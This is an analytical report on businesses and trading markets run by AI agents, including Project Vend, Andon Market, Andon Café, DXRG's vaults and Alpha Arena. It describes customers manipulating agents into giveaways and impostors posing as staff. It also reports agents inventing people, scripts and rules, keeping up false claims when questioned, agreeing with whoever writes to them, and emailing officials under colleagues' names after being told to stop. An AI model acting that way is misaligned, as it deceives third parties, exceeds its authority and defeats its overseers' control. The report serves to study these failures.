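Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent then sold for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Around 1 April the agent reported a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, and then promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The episode seems to have cost little, but the agent had already invented a payment account, and the same kind of error could lead an agent to invent a supplier's quote.

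### Customers who argued with the shopkeeper

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by the company's staff. At each site, people usually tried to trick the agent several times a day.

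One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, declared a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but that is closer to a paper value. The shop would have lost the money only when the customer spent the credit and somebody bought the goods, and nobody bought them. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

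In another case, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The harness showed the agent only each user's name, so the agent couldn't tell the impostors from the employee. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

A better harness would have prevented the MacBook trick, but the happy hour involved no disguise. The agent's instructions and its customers' messages both become text in a prompt. Unless the harness intervenes, only the model's judgement puts the owner's wish for profit above a customer's wish for a bargain. Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame the models' training, which rewards helping whoever is talking. Andon Labs found that it often helped when its staff or a sympathetic customer reminded an agent of its profit goal. But the reminder is just another message in the prompt,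 and the next customer can argue against it.

The same eagerness to please makes it harder to oversee an agent by asking it questions. An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee about a nonexistent internal script for filling Amazon shopping carts. It maintained the claim under repeated questioning and listed the script's supposed inputs. Another agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and a safety inspection report.

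Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters could try the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that they got its entire inventory for free and the business went bankrupt. The human check on purchases that stopped the MacBook orders does not prevent giveaways, because the goods are already in the machine. A minimum price in the checkout software would have set a hard limit on such losses.

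Unlike most shops' customers, the AI engineers and reporters were trying to break the agent for fun or for a story, and Andon Labs accepts that this made the trials less realistic. The trials therefore probably exaggerate how often ordinary customers would persuade an agent to give away its stock. I would not rely on that too much for an agent with a public address, though, because a thief has more reason to persist than someone testing the agent for fun or for a story.

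### Phase two: what helped

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

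Anthropic considers making the agent follow procedures one of the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt now told the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but its quotes were more realistic. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the effect of this change.

Another change was to add a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The fall in discounts therefore doesn't show whether Cash saved any money. To take an invented example, 50 discounts of $2 and 5 refunds of $15 a week would cost a shop $175,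 while 10 discounts and 15 refunds of the same size would cost $245. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message Cash set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. A second agent, which handled only custom merchandise, did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because of the clear division of labour.

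It is hard to say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Anthropic altered the models, tools and prompts throughout, and some of the gain may have come from the customers, its own employees, who were getting tired of pestering the agent for discounts.

People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, so the organisers had to restore Cash to the post.

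### Andon Market: hiring and scheduling

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to turn a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna chose the books, candles and games, found painters and bought an internet connection. But NBC News reports that the team gave it a list of priorities before the launch, such as hiring someone to run the shop from day to day.

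Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, most lasting 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one said she couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have a face.

Some of the more serious allegations about Luna are weakly supported. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna offered women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, but doesn't say whether experience or duties differed. It also reports that Luna saw on security footage that an employee was using a phone, and changed the staff handbook in response. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written database entry, adds that Luna lied about what it had done and tried to hire someone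 in Afghanistan.

The scheduling mistakes were more ordinary. According to Moneywise, Luna forgot to book anyone for the shop's second day and arranged an early Sunday visit for a technician and an Andon Labs employee who was not due to work. Luna also booked too few people for busy weekends and changed the schedule after talking to the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

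### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced what it believed to be the first case of an AI boss firing a human employee. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo (2026) analyzed the decision using the shop's logs in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, for Time magazine. According to the logs, people played a much larger part in the decision than the announcement suggests.

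Even the rule that the worker broke was prompted by a human. Andon Labs had asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for staff, and Luna, finding none, wrote a handbook. Under its attendance policy, as described in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and excused every late arrival. Once, the worker promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the worker clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late.

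Eventually an Andon Labs employee asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, since the file contained no earlier formal step. The employee replied that several conversations about lateness had already taken place offline, and added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Luna then recommended dismissal. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that Petersson admitted to Time that the employee's remark was "a leading question". People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

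Stan (2026) writes in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna had been issuing warnings for months. The logs make that doubtful, because Luna noted that there was no formal step on file. Stan also says the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs, which is more likely to know, said in its announcement that it was Opus 4.8.

The Andon Labs employee reminded Luna of the rule, supplied the missing facts and hinted at the answer. Luna did nothing until prompted, and it first recommended a warning. Calling the dismissal Luna's decision is therefore about as misleading as calling Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT spontaneous when Ayrey had just asked about it. Andon Labs later replayed the case on seven models and said most would have done the same. If the replays included the leading question, the result mainly shows that most models follow a person's hint.

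Luna was stricter when the worker left the shop open and empty during a shift. It wrote "STOP, please do not leave" and recorded a significant performance issue. A single camera image is enough to show that an empty shop is a problem, whereas a late arrival matters mostly as part of a pattern, which an agent can see only if it remembers the earlier ones. Poor memory may not fully explain Luna's leniency about lateness, though. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee opened 91 minutes late after promising to be half an hour late, and Luna logged "no issue". Luna also tended to agree with whoever was writing to it, first the late worker and then the company's employee, much as Claudius had agreed with people who wanted discounts.

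### What Andon Market earned and spent

The shop's balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186, according to The Indian Express and Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret. Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of April, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. If the balance was then about $87,000, it fell by roughly $7,400 a month until mid-August, slightly less than the rent. Either sales covered wages, stock and the fees for running the model, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account. The second seems more likely. The iter.ca post *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes few customers and two employees with little to do during a visit in April, and the headline of SFGATE's September report, which Slashdot reproduces, mentions "no customers".

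Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life. That looks too low if it means sales. Rent is about $247 a day, and one worker at an assumed $20 an hour would cost another $160 a day, based on the 56 weekly opening hours listed on Andon Market's website. If the goods cost half their sale price, the shop needs about $810 a day in sales to cover these costs, before paying for the model, electricity or a second worker. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

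The lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's whole budget. The founders had made the largest financial decision before Luna made any, and Luna could not have moved the shop somewhere cheaper, however well it chose stock.

### Andon Café: too many eggs, then no buns

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini, with instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. By 12 May the café had taken in about $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the spending went on one-off setup costs, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss*.

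Mona, the agent running the café, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The staff displayed the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Some days there was too much bread. On others Mona ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. Lobstar Wilde lost track of 52 million crypto tokens in a similar way. A balance check would have prevented that mistake or made it less likely, and a stock list in the harness would help Mona.

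Andon Labs later switched Mona to GPT-5.5. When a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), most of the menu was unavailable because Mona hadn't ordered the ingredients. It now checked stock down to the box and had bought a cold plate because a sandwich fridge cost more. The barista thought the new model explained the change. He may be right, but a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000 (about $1,700 out of $28,000), and any manager might order less with so little money. To tell whether the model or the low balance caused the change, Andon Labs would have to run the old and new models with the same balance.

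The reports also give different budgets, $21,000 in May and $28,000 in June. Andon Labs may have added money in between, which would mean the café relied on people for extra funding as well as for staff.

Mona still made practical mistakes with GPT-5.5. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the baristas, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no way to get in.

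In the most serious incident, which involved no money, Mona sent emails to officials in the names of Andon Labs employees while applying for an alcohol licence, because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona may have forgotten the instruction or read it as covering only the first colleague. Either way, telling it to stop was the wrong safeguard. Software that fixed the name on every outgoing email would have prevented the second attempt.

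By November the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days model fees alone matched or exceeded revenue. In its first weeks the café had taken in over $200 a day, presumably with help from curious visitors.

### The people behind "AI-run"

The record shows that people did a good deal of work across all three businesses, including making some decisions. Petersson, however, describes the café as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026).

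| Business | Work that people did | Decisions that people made or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Office vending machines | Restocking, deliveries, refunds, playing the wholesaler | Approving purchases, blocking an email, stopping the onion contract and the $10 wage |
| Andon Market | Serving customers, signing the lease, getting permits | Setting early priorities, correcting weekend staffing, steering and carrying out the dismissal |
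| Andon Café | Making coffee, registering the business, filing taxes, maintaining the till | Choosing the model, ordering Mona to stop using colleagues' names |

The agent, Mona, had no BankID, Sweden's digital identity, so people had to handle anything that required it. Mona avoided BankID where possible, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because that supplier didn't ask for it, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*.

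Andon Labs legally employs the staff in both shops and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages. This protects workers from an agent's mistakes, which is to the company's credit, but it also means the agent's results omit some of the costs of those mistakes.

Supervision costs money too. If an Andon Labs employee who earns $60 an hour spent an hour a day reading Luna's messages and fixing problems, that would come to $1,800 a month, almost a quarter of the rent. An ordinary owner would have to count that cost when deciding whether an agent was cheaper than a manager.

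### Publicity or early warning

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market other than marketing. The criticism has some merit. The shop's home page lists its coverage in the New York Times and on NBC News, and the Y Combinator recruitment page *Andon Labs* advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". A company with that ambition benefits when journalists credit an AI with firing someone.

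Andon Labs says it runs the businesses to expose failures before agents operate without oversight. It has published many embarrassing ones, including a $1 Cybertruck and a manager that forgot its own rules. A company interested only in selling autonomy would not have disclosed the leading question. However, the selection probably favours funny failures, such as the 6,000 napkins, over dull ones, such as an electricity contract at a poor price.

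An early warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2025 a human reviewer stopped a vending agent's email to MIT about licensing algorithms, and Andon Labs promised to keep people involved in high-stakes actions. The following year Mona emailed a licensing office under false names, so either nobody reviewed the emails first or the review failed.

The outsiders who dealt with Mona had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Swedish police had to send back an application for outdoor seating because it contained Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen, and suppliers received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it tried to undo its mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that this is unethical and that a person should approve actions that affect other people. The experiment would have lost very little under such a rule, because a reviewer could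 have recorded the false names and the sketch and then blocked them. The organisers' strongest reply would be that staged suppliers, like those in Project Vend, can't reveal how an agent treats real ones, but Mona could still have dealt with real suppliers under review.

### No human-run shop to compare with

The fall in Andon Market's balance can't show whether Luna is a worse manager than a human, or by how much, because no human was given the same $100,000, expensive premises and unusual mix of candles and books on AI. New shops and cafés often lose money under human managers too. Petersson's remark that a human boss would have fired the late worker much sooner is plausible, and another employee agreed with him, but it is still a guess.

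Publicity makes it harder to compare the agents with human managers. Some customers came because an AI was in charge, and they would not have spent money there under a human manager. Their spending may have made the agents look better than they were, particularly in the café's first weeks.

Human help, by contrast, hides some of the agents' errors. People blocked the MacBook purchases and prompted the agent to reconsider the happy hour, so the accounts don't show what those agents would have lost alone. No trial was run without helpers, so the results reflect the combined work of the agents and the people helping them.

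Some failures can be judged without comparing the agent to a person, since sending customers' payments to an imaginary account or signing a colleague's name to official letters is bad management whoever does it. To compare profit, Andon Labs could alternate Luna with a hired manager every two months in the same shop, with the same budget and staff, ideally without telling customers which one was in charge. It would also need to log every hour of outside help.

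## Complete logs: 3,505 agents trading real money

Each of Andon Labs' businesses had one agent, so nobody could tell how the same agent would have behaved under another owner's instructions. In early 2026, the company DX Research Group (DXRG) ran DX Terminal Pro, a market where thousands of agents traded at once. The agents all used the same model and harness, but each owner wrote their own mandate. The 2.3% fee in the example of Ana and Ben comes from this market. Barton and colleagues built the market and logged every call to the model, along with the owner's settings, the finished prompt, the output, the checks and the resulting transaction.

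Owners deposited ether, a widely used cryptocurrency, in 3,505 vaults, each a smart contract with a single agent. The agents all ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and traded 12 memecoins on a blockchain called Base. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, dates the event from 26 February to 18 March and reports 3,454 active vaults.

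The agents called the model 7.5 million times and produced about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, so roughly 96% of calls ended without a trade. An agent that ran for all 21 days made over 6,000 calls. The average agent made only about 2,100, so many owners probably joined late, paused their agents or left early.

### What the owners could decide

In a press release, DXRG (2026) described the owners as "locked out" and able only to watch, but also explained that owners could write strategies, adjust settings and withdraw their money at any time. They had no button to buy or sell a token of their choice.

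Each owner could set five sliders from 1 to 5 to control how often the agent traded, how risky its tokens were, how much it spent at once, how long it held tokens and how widely it spread the money. Owners could also write strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date. They could pause the agent, withdraw unspent ether, or have the vault sell everything.

Even the ban on owners choosing trades was fairly loose. DXRG's prompt included a category of high-priority strategies called "immediate action", which covered orders such as "buy now" and "sell 50%". An owner who wanted a particular token could write an order for it and wait about five minutes for the next call to the model. The model might misread the order or the software might block it, but a purchase made this way is effectively the owner's decision. Separating such trades from the agent's own picks requires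 reading the strategy text beside each trade.

| Control | Who set it | Hard limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders | Owner | No, text in the prompt |
| Written strategies | Owner | No, text in the prompt |
| Waiting times, such as 40 minutes before rebuying a token just sold | DXRG | No, text in the prompt |
| Largest trade, from 5% to 100% of available ether | Owner | Yes |
| Largest slippage (the gap between expected and actual price), from 0.1% to 50% | Owner | Yes |
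| List of permitted tokens | DXRG | Yes |
| Ban on withdrawals by the agent | DXRG | Yes, in the smart contract |

An owner could set the maximum trade size to 100% and the maximum slippage to 50%. Software would still enforce both limits, but they would stop almost no trades.

### One decision, from mandate to trade

Suppose an owner holds POOPCOIN, one of the twelve tokens, and writes a high-priority strategy to sell half if the price rises 40% above what they paid.

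1. The strategy and the slider settings go onto the blockchain, which gives the mandate a public, dated record.
2. At the next call, the harness reads the latest settings and fills in a template. The finished prompt contains DXRG's trading rules, a table of prices and volumes for every token, the owner's strategies and sliders, the vault's balances and average purchase prices, and the agent's recent actions.
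3. The model compares the current price with the purchase price and outputs its one request. A request to sell includes the token, the amount and a line or two of explanation.
4. DXRG's software checks the request against the hard limits. It rejects malformed requests, tokens that are not on the list, and amounts above the vault's balance or the owner's cap.
5. If the request passes, the software sends a swap to the vault's contract. The trade settles, the fee comes out, and the log records the result.

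The last two steps don't test whether the model understood the strategy. If it sold after a 14% rise, the sale would pass every check.

### Mandates that the model misread

Barton and colleagues found the main misreadings before launch by running test populations of about 2,000 agents and replaying 3,000 saved situations under different versions of the prompt. The replays are the study's best evidence about causes because they changed only the prompt and kept the market, the portfolio and the owner's settings the same.

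In 57% of sell decisions, the model's reasoning cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt was full of law-like wording and included the agent's earlier decisions, so a rule invented in one call could come back in the next as a precedent. After the team removed the law-like wording, labelled earlier decisions as context and banned invented rules and thresholds, the share fell to 3%.

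Fabrication plainly persisted in live trading after the fix, although the test result looks like near-complete success. A ban on invented rules can teach a model to stop naming them while it keeps selling for the same reasons, and the live results give some grounds for suspecting this. In the follow-up, Barton and colleagues report fabrication in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. Among decisions to do nothing, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. Most calls ended in doing nothing, so the model was making something up in nearly half of all its decisions. The 3% covered only sales in a test population, so it is not strictly comparable with the live rates.

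The second failure came from the order of sentences in the prompt. The team moved the sentence about fees to the top, which raised the rate at which agents cited it from 3% to 74%. Agents would then notice a price move but decline to trade because of the fee, though neither the model nor the market had changed. Fees were the leading reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. That share fell below 10% after the team put the fee next to a reminder that these tokens typically move 10% to 50% in a day.

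The order of instructions in the prompt also weakened owners' strategies. An early version put general advice on pacing before the exceptions for high-priority strategies. Until the team moved the exceptions first, the pacing advice still caused 68.6% of the decisions to do nothing.

Barton and colleagues call the reluctance to trade "fee paralysis", but avoiding trades made some sense because each swap costs 2.3% of the money. Buying and selling the whole stake ten times takes 20 swaps and leaves 0.977^20, or about 63%, of the stake if prices don't change. DXRG wanted agents that invested promptly when an owner's settings justified it, and it measured its repairs partly by how much money the agents invested, though an owner might have preferred the hesitant version.

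Numbers caused a third kind of misreading. The team gave each setting of the trading-activity slider a minimum share of calls on which the agent should do nothing. These minimums were meant as a loose guide to pace, but the model treated them as targets. Agents on the highest setting then traded in 8.3% of calls, less often than agents on setting 3 (10.7%) or setting 4 (12.9%). The model also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a goal of exactly a third per token, and some agents rebalanced towards it at every call. Replacing the slider's numbers with comparisons in words restored the intended order of the settings.

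The costliest misreading in testing concerned the tournament's rules. Every few days DXRG "reaped" the token with the lowest total value. It removed the token from the market, used the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token, and compensated holders in proportion to what they held. When a test token called DOGPANTS was about to be reaped, its price crashed, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours even though holding on could have paid better. The prompt had described the crash before the compensation. After the team reversed the order, the affected test population had 78.0% of its money invested, up from 42.9%. Barton and colleagues say they supplied the facts and left the decision to the agent, but the final prompt also included a warning that selling early could forfeit compensation and add fees, which favours holding.

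Finally, some agents traded at fixed intervals. The model's stated reasons for trading began to include how long ago the last trade was, such as "6 ticks ago" (a tick is one call). The team banned this and filtered repeated entries out of the agent's memory. It reports fewer cases afterwards but gives no figure.

No owner had asked for any of this. DXRG wrote the sentences that the model misread, and an owner looking only at the sliders could not have known why the agent was selling.

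### Settings in the live market

DXRG kept the harness unchanged for the 21 days, so differences between vaults came mostly from the owners' choices and what each agent already held. Agents traded in 2.8% of calls on the lowest activity setting and 16.8% on the highest. At 12 to 15 calls an hour, that is roughly 8 to 10 trades a day compared with 48 to 60. The trade-size slider worked best, moving the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. The sliders for holding time and diversification had weaker effects because DXRG's safety rules also affected those decisions.

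Owners picked their own settings, so those who chose 5 may also have written bolder strategies. But the team had tested each setting on the same saved situations before launch, so the sliders themselves probably caused most of the difference between settings.

Sliders and strategies could contradict each other. According to the follow-up, agents on the lowest activity setting whose owners had written insistent strategies traded in 3.95% of calls, against 1.51% for the comparison group. Barton and colleagues take this as evidence that the slider still limited trading. It did keep trading far below the top setting's 16.8%, but an owner who expected the slider to be a ceiling got 2.6 times the comparison group's activity. On DXRG's next platform, written strategies routinely overrode the same slider. Both times, the company's design determined which instruction took priority, and owners can't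 tell which one does by looking at the slider. The same problem could also arise with the accounts that retail brokers offer for agents.

### Herding

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not talk to one another, but they all saw the same table of prices and volumes. Each purchase made FEET look more popular in the next agent's prompt.

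At the peak, agents bought FEET 441 times in one minute. If DXRG spread its calls evenly, it was calling the model about 690 to 860 times a minute, so at least half of the agents it called in that minute bought FEET. The token's early buyers seem to have done badly, though some may have sold at a profit. Of the 908 who bought on its launch day, 826 had sold by the time the team measured, and 89% of the remaining 82 were at a loss.

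The sales figures are harder to interpret. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least 10 vaults (0.3% of the active ones) sold the same token within 10 minutes. If half of the 300,000 actions were sales, the 12 tokens averaged about four sales each every 10 minutes, and ordinary busy periods would often reach ten. The largest cascade, in which agents sold POOPCOIN 438 times with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales, is more striking.

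The follow-up also reports that portfolios grew more alike. The average overlap between pairs of vaults, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. But the tournament kept removing tokens, and with fewer to choose from, portfolios would overlap more even if every agent picked at random.

Barton and colleagues cite opposing trades as a sign of diversity, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the token being traded. This measure counts a period as two-sided even if it has 400 purchases and only one sale.

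The shared model probably contributed to the herding, but every agent also had the same prompt structure and market data, and human traders chase popular memecoins too. A mixture of models might not have reduced the herding much. In a separate test of 18,560 model calls, the team swapped the tokens' names while keeping their market statistics. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen showed similar preferences among names, and tokens named after animals did better than others, although the models' explanations cited market data. Running the same market twice, once with one model and once with several, would test whether sharing a model increases herding. Herding is different from price collusion, which researchers have tested in controlled experiments.

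### Who made money

In the follow-up by Barton and colleagues, the median return was 0.492 times the stake, so the typical owner lost about half. Only 16.2% of vaults finished with a profit. An agent that did nothing for three weeks would have kept all its ether and done better than most of the others.

Owners as a group nevertheless withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited (4,589 of 4,984). This share can differ from the median vault's result because the median counts every vault equally, however small. For example, if nine vaults with 1 ether each lose half and one with 91 ether loses 3.5, the median vault has lost half its money, but the ten together still have 92%. Owners with large deposits may have traded less, withdrawn unspent ether early, or profited at the expense of those with small ones.

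Fees explain only part of the losses. They came to roughly $460,000, or 2.3% of about $20 million in trades, while owners had already deposited $6.1 million by the second day. A vault would have had to swap its entire stake about 30 times to lose half its value through fees alone. Some agents may have traded that much, but many owners must also have lost money on falling tokens.

According to Barton and colleagues, owners who gave concrete instructions, specifying exit conditions or changes to settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The 87 owners who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat had the highest success rate, at 41%.

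The follow-up uses the same 4.2 to compare with "the median". That can't mean the overall rate of 16.2%, because 4.2 times 16.2% is 68%, and the team says the highest rate in any active group was 41%. The original comparison, with owners who gave vague instructions, makes more sense. If the 41% maximum also applies to owners who gave concrete instructions, fewer than 10% of those who gave vague ones made a profit.

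These comparisons are not randomised. Someone who writes "sell half at a 40% gain" has probably traded before, and may also have chosen better tokens or traded less often. The group of 87 owners is small, only about 36 of them made a profit, and the researchers singled them out after seeing the results. Vaults with mostly Chinese strategies also did better than those with mostly English ones. That could be because Qwen handles Chinese well, but it could equally be because the strategies differed in how specific they were. DXRG could have tested whether setting exit prices helps by giving a random half of its owners a form with blanks for those prices and the other half a free text box.

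The pre-launch tests still make part of the claim believable, because a vague request leaves more for the model to fill in, and these agents filled gaps with invented rules. The advice to use numbers is consistent with the trouble DXRG had when it put numbers in its own prompt. That trouble came from numbers meant as loose guidance, which the model treated as exact. A price at which to sell is meant as a trigger, and the model can check whether it has been reached.

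### What outsiders can check

Barton and colleagues ran the market, wrote the prompt, chose what to measure and reported the results. Outsiders can check trades, deposits and owners' settings on the blockchain, but the figures for invented rules and fees in the model's reasoning depend on DXRG's internal records. For the pre-launch tests, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 4,900 samples of that reasoning. Even perfect labels would only classify what the model wrote, which may differ from what produced the trade.

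The best-known number, a 99.9% success rate for settlement, is easy to misread because it counts only requests that had passed DXRG's checks and gone to the blockchain. If agents made 1,000 requests to trade, the software rejected 100, and one of the remaining 900 failed, the published rate would be 99.9%, although only 89.9% of the requests succeeded. The follow-up describes the figure as internal and from a single source. The figure shows that the software could carry out a valid order, which matters to an owner, but a sale based on "Rule A" would also count as a success.

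DXRG has an interest in showing that its harness makes agents reliable. But alongside the 99.9% figure, it published results that weaken that case, including the median loss and the continuing fabrication, and it retracted three of its own findings from later work. This suggests that it wasn't only trying to promote its agents.

### A second fleet, mostly with play money

The follow-up also covers DXRG's next platform, where 500 to 599 agents traded from June to August 2026. Most had $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. Traders can use leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. The exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) a position when losses use up the money behind it.

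The owner's risk slider largely determined leverage. Median leverage was 5 times the stake in both calm and volatile markets, although prices swung 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. DXRG tried having the model calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation, but the agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size as before. As with the fees, including a fact in the model's reasoning did not guarantee a sensible response.

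The clearest causal result comes from a list in the prompt that owners never saw. It showed the three tokens or other assets with the largest gains, but not the fourth. Agents chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although market conditions were nearly the same for both. Whoever decides where such a list ends is therefore directing the agents' money without writing any instruction.

One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted. It was still citing the strategy three weeks later because the strategy remained in its saved notes. A harness can prevent this by removing related notes whenever an owner deletes a strategy. Lobstar Wilde had the opposite problem, losing a fact it needed when its memory failed.

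These agents did worse than human traders on the same exchange. Over one week, 15% of them were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human accounts. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which probably favours successful traders. But the simulated accounts paid no slippage and were liquidated later than real ones, so agents using real accounts would have done even worse.

### Alpha Arena: one prompt, several models

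DXRG kept the model fixed and varied the mandate. Alpha Arena, a series of contests that the startup Nof1 launched in October 2025, instead compares different models under the same mandate. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which leading models each received $10,000 in real money to trade without human intervention. Nof1 directed all of them with the same prompt, since there were no individual owners to write strategies.

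Six models traded cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%. The six started with a total of $60,000 and ended with about $42,300. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the same result for the two winners but different losses for the others, such as 31% for Claude. ForkLog's figures are probably more reliable because they come from the organiser at the close of the season.

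Season 1.5, the latest to be completed, ended in early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares in four contests with different instructions, again with $10,000 each time. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the models lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12%. It made money in all four contests, according to a post by Azhang quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore had only two profitable results in 28 attempts.

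Models given the same mandate also differed in how often they traded. In the contest where they could see their rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. In the first season, Qwen had made only 43 trades to Gemini's 238, according to Sina. The market, the instructions and possibly the model version had changed in between, so a model's trading habits in one contest may not predict its habits in the next. Nof1 and DXRG both found that small changes in the prompt's wording could affect how often a model traded and how much it risked.

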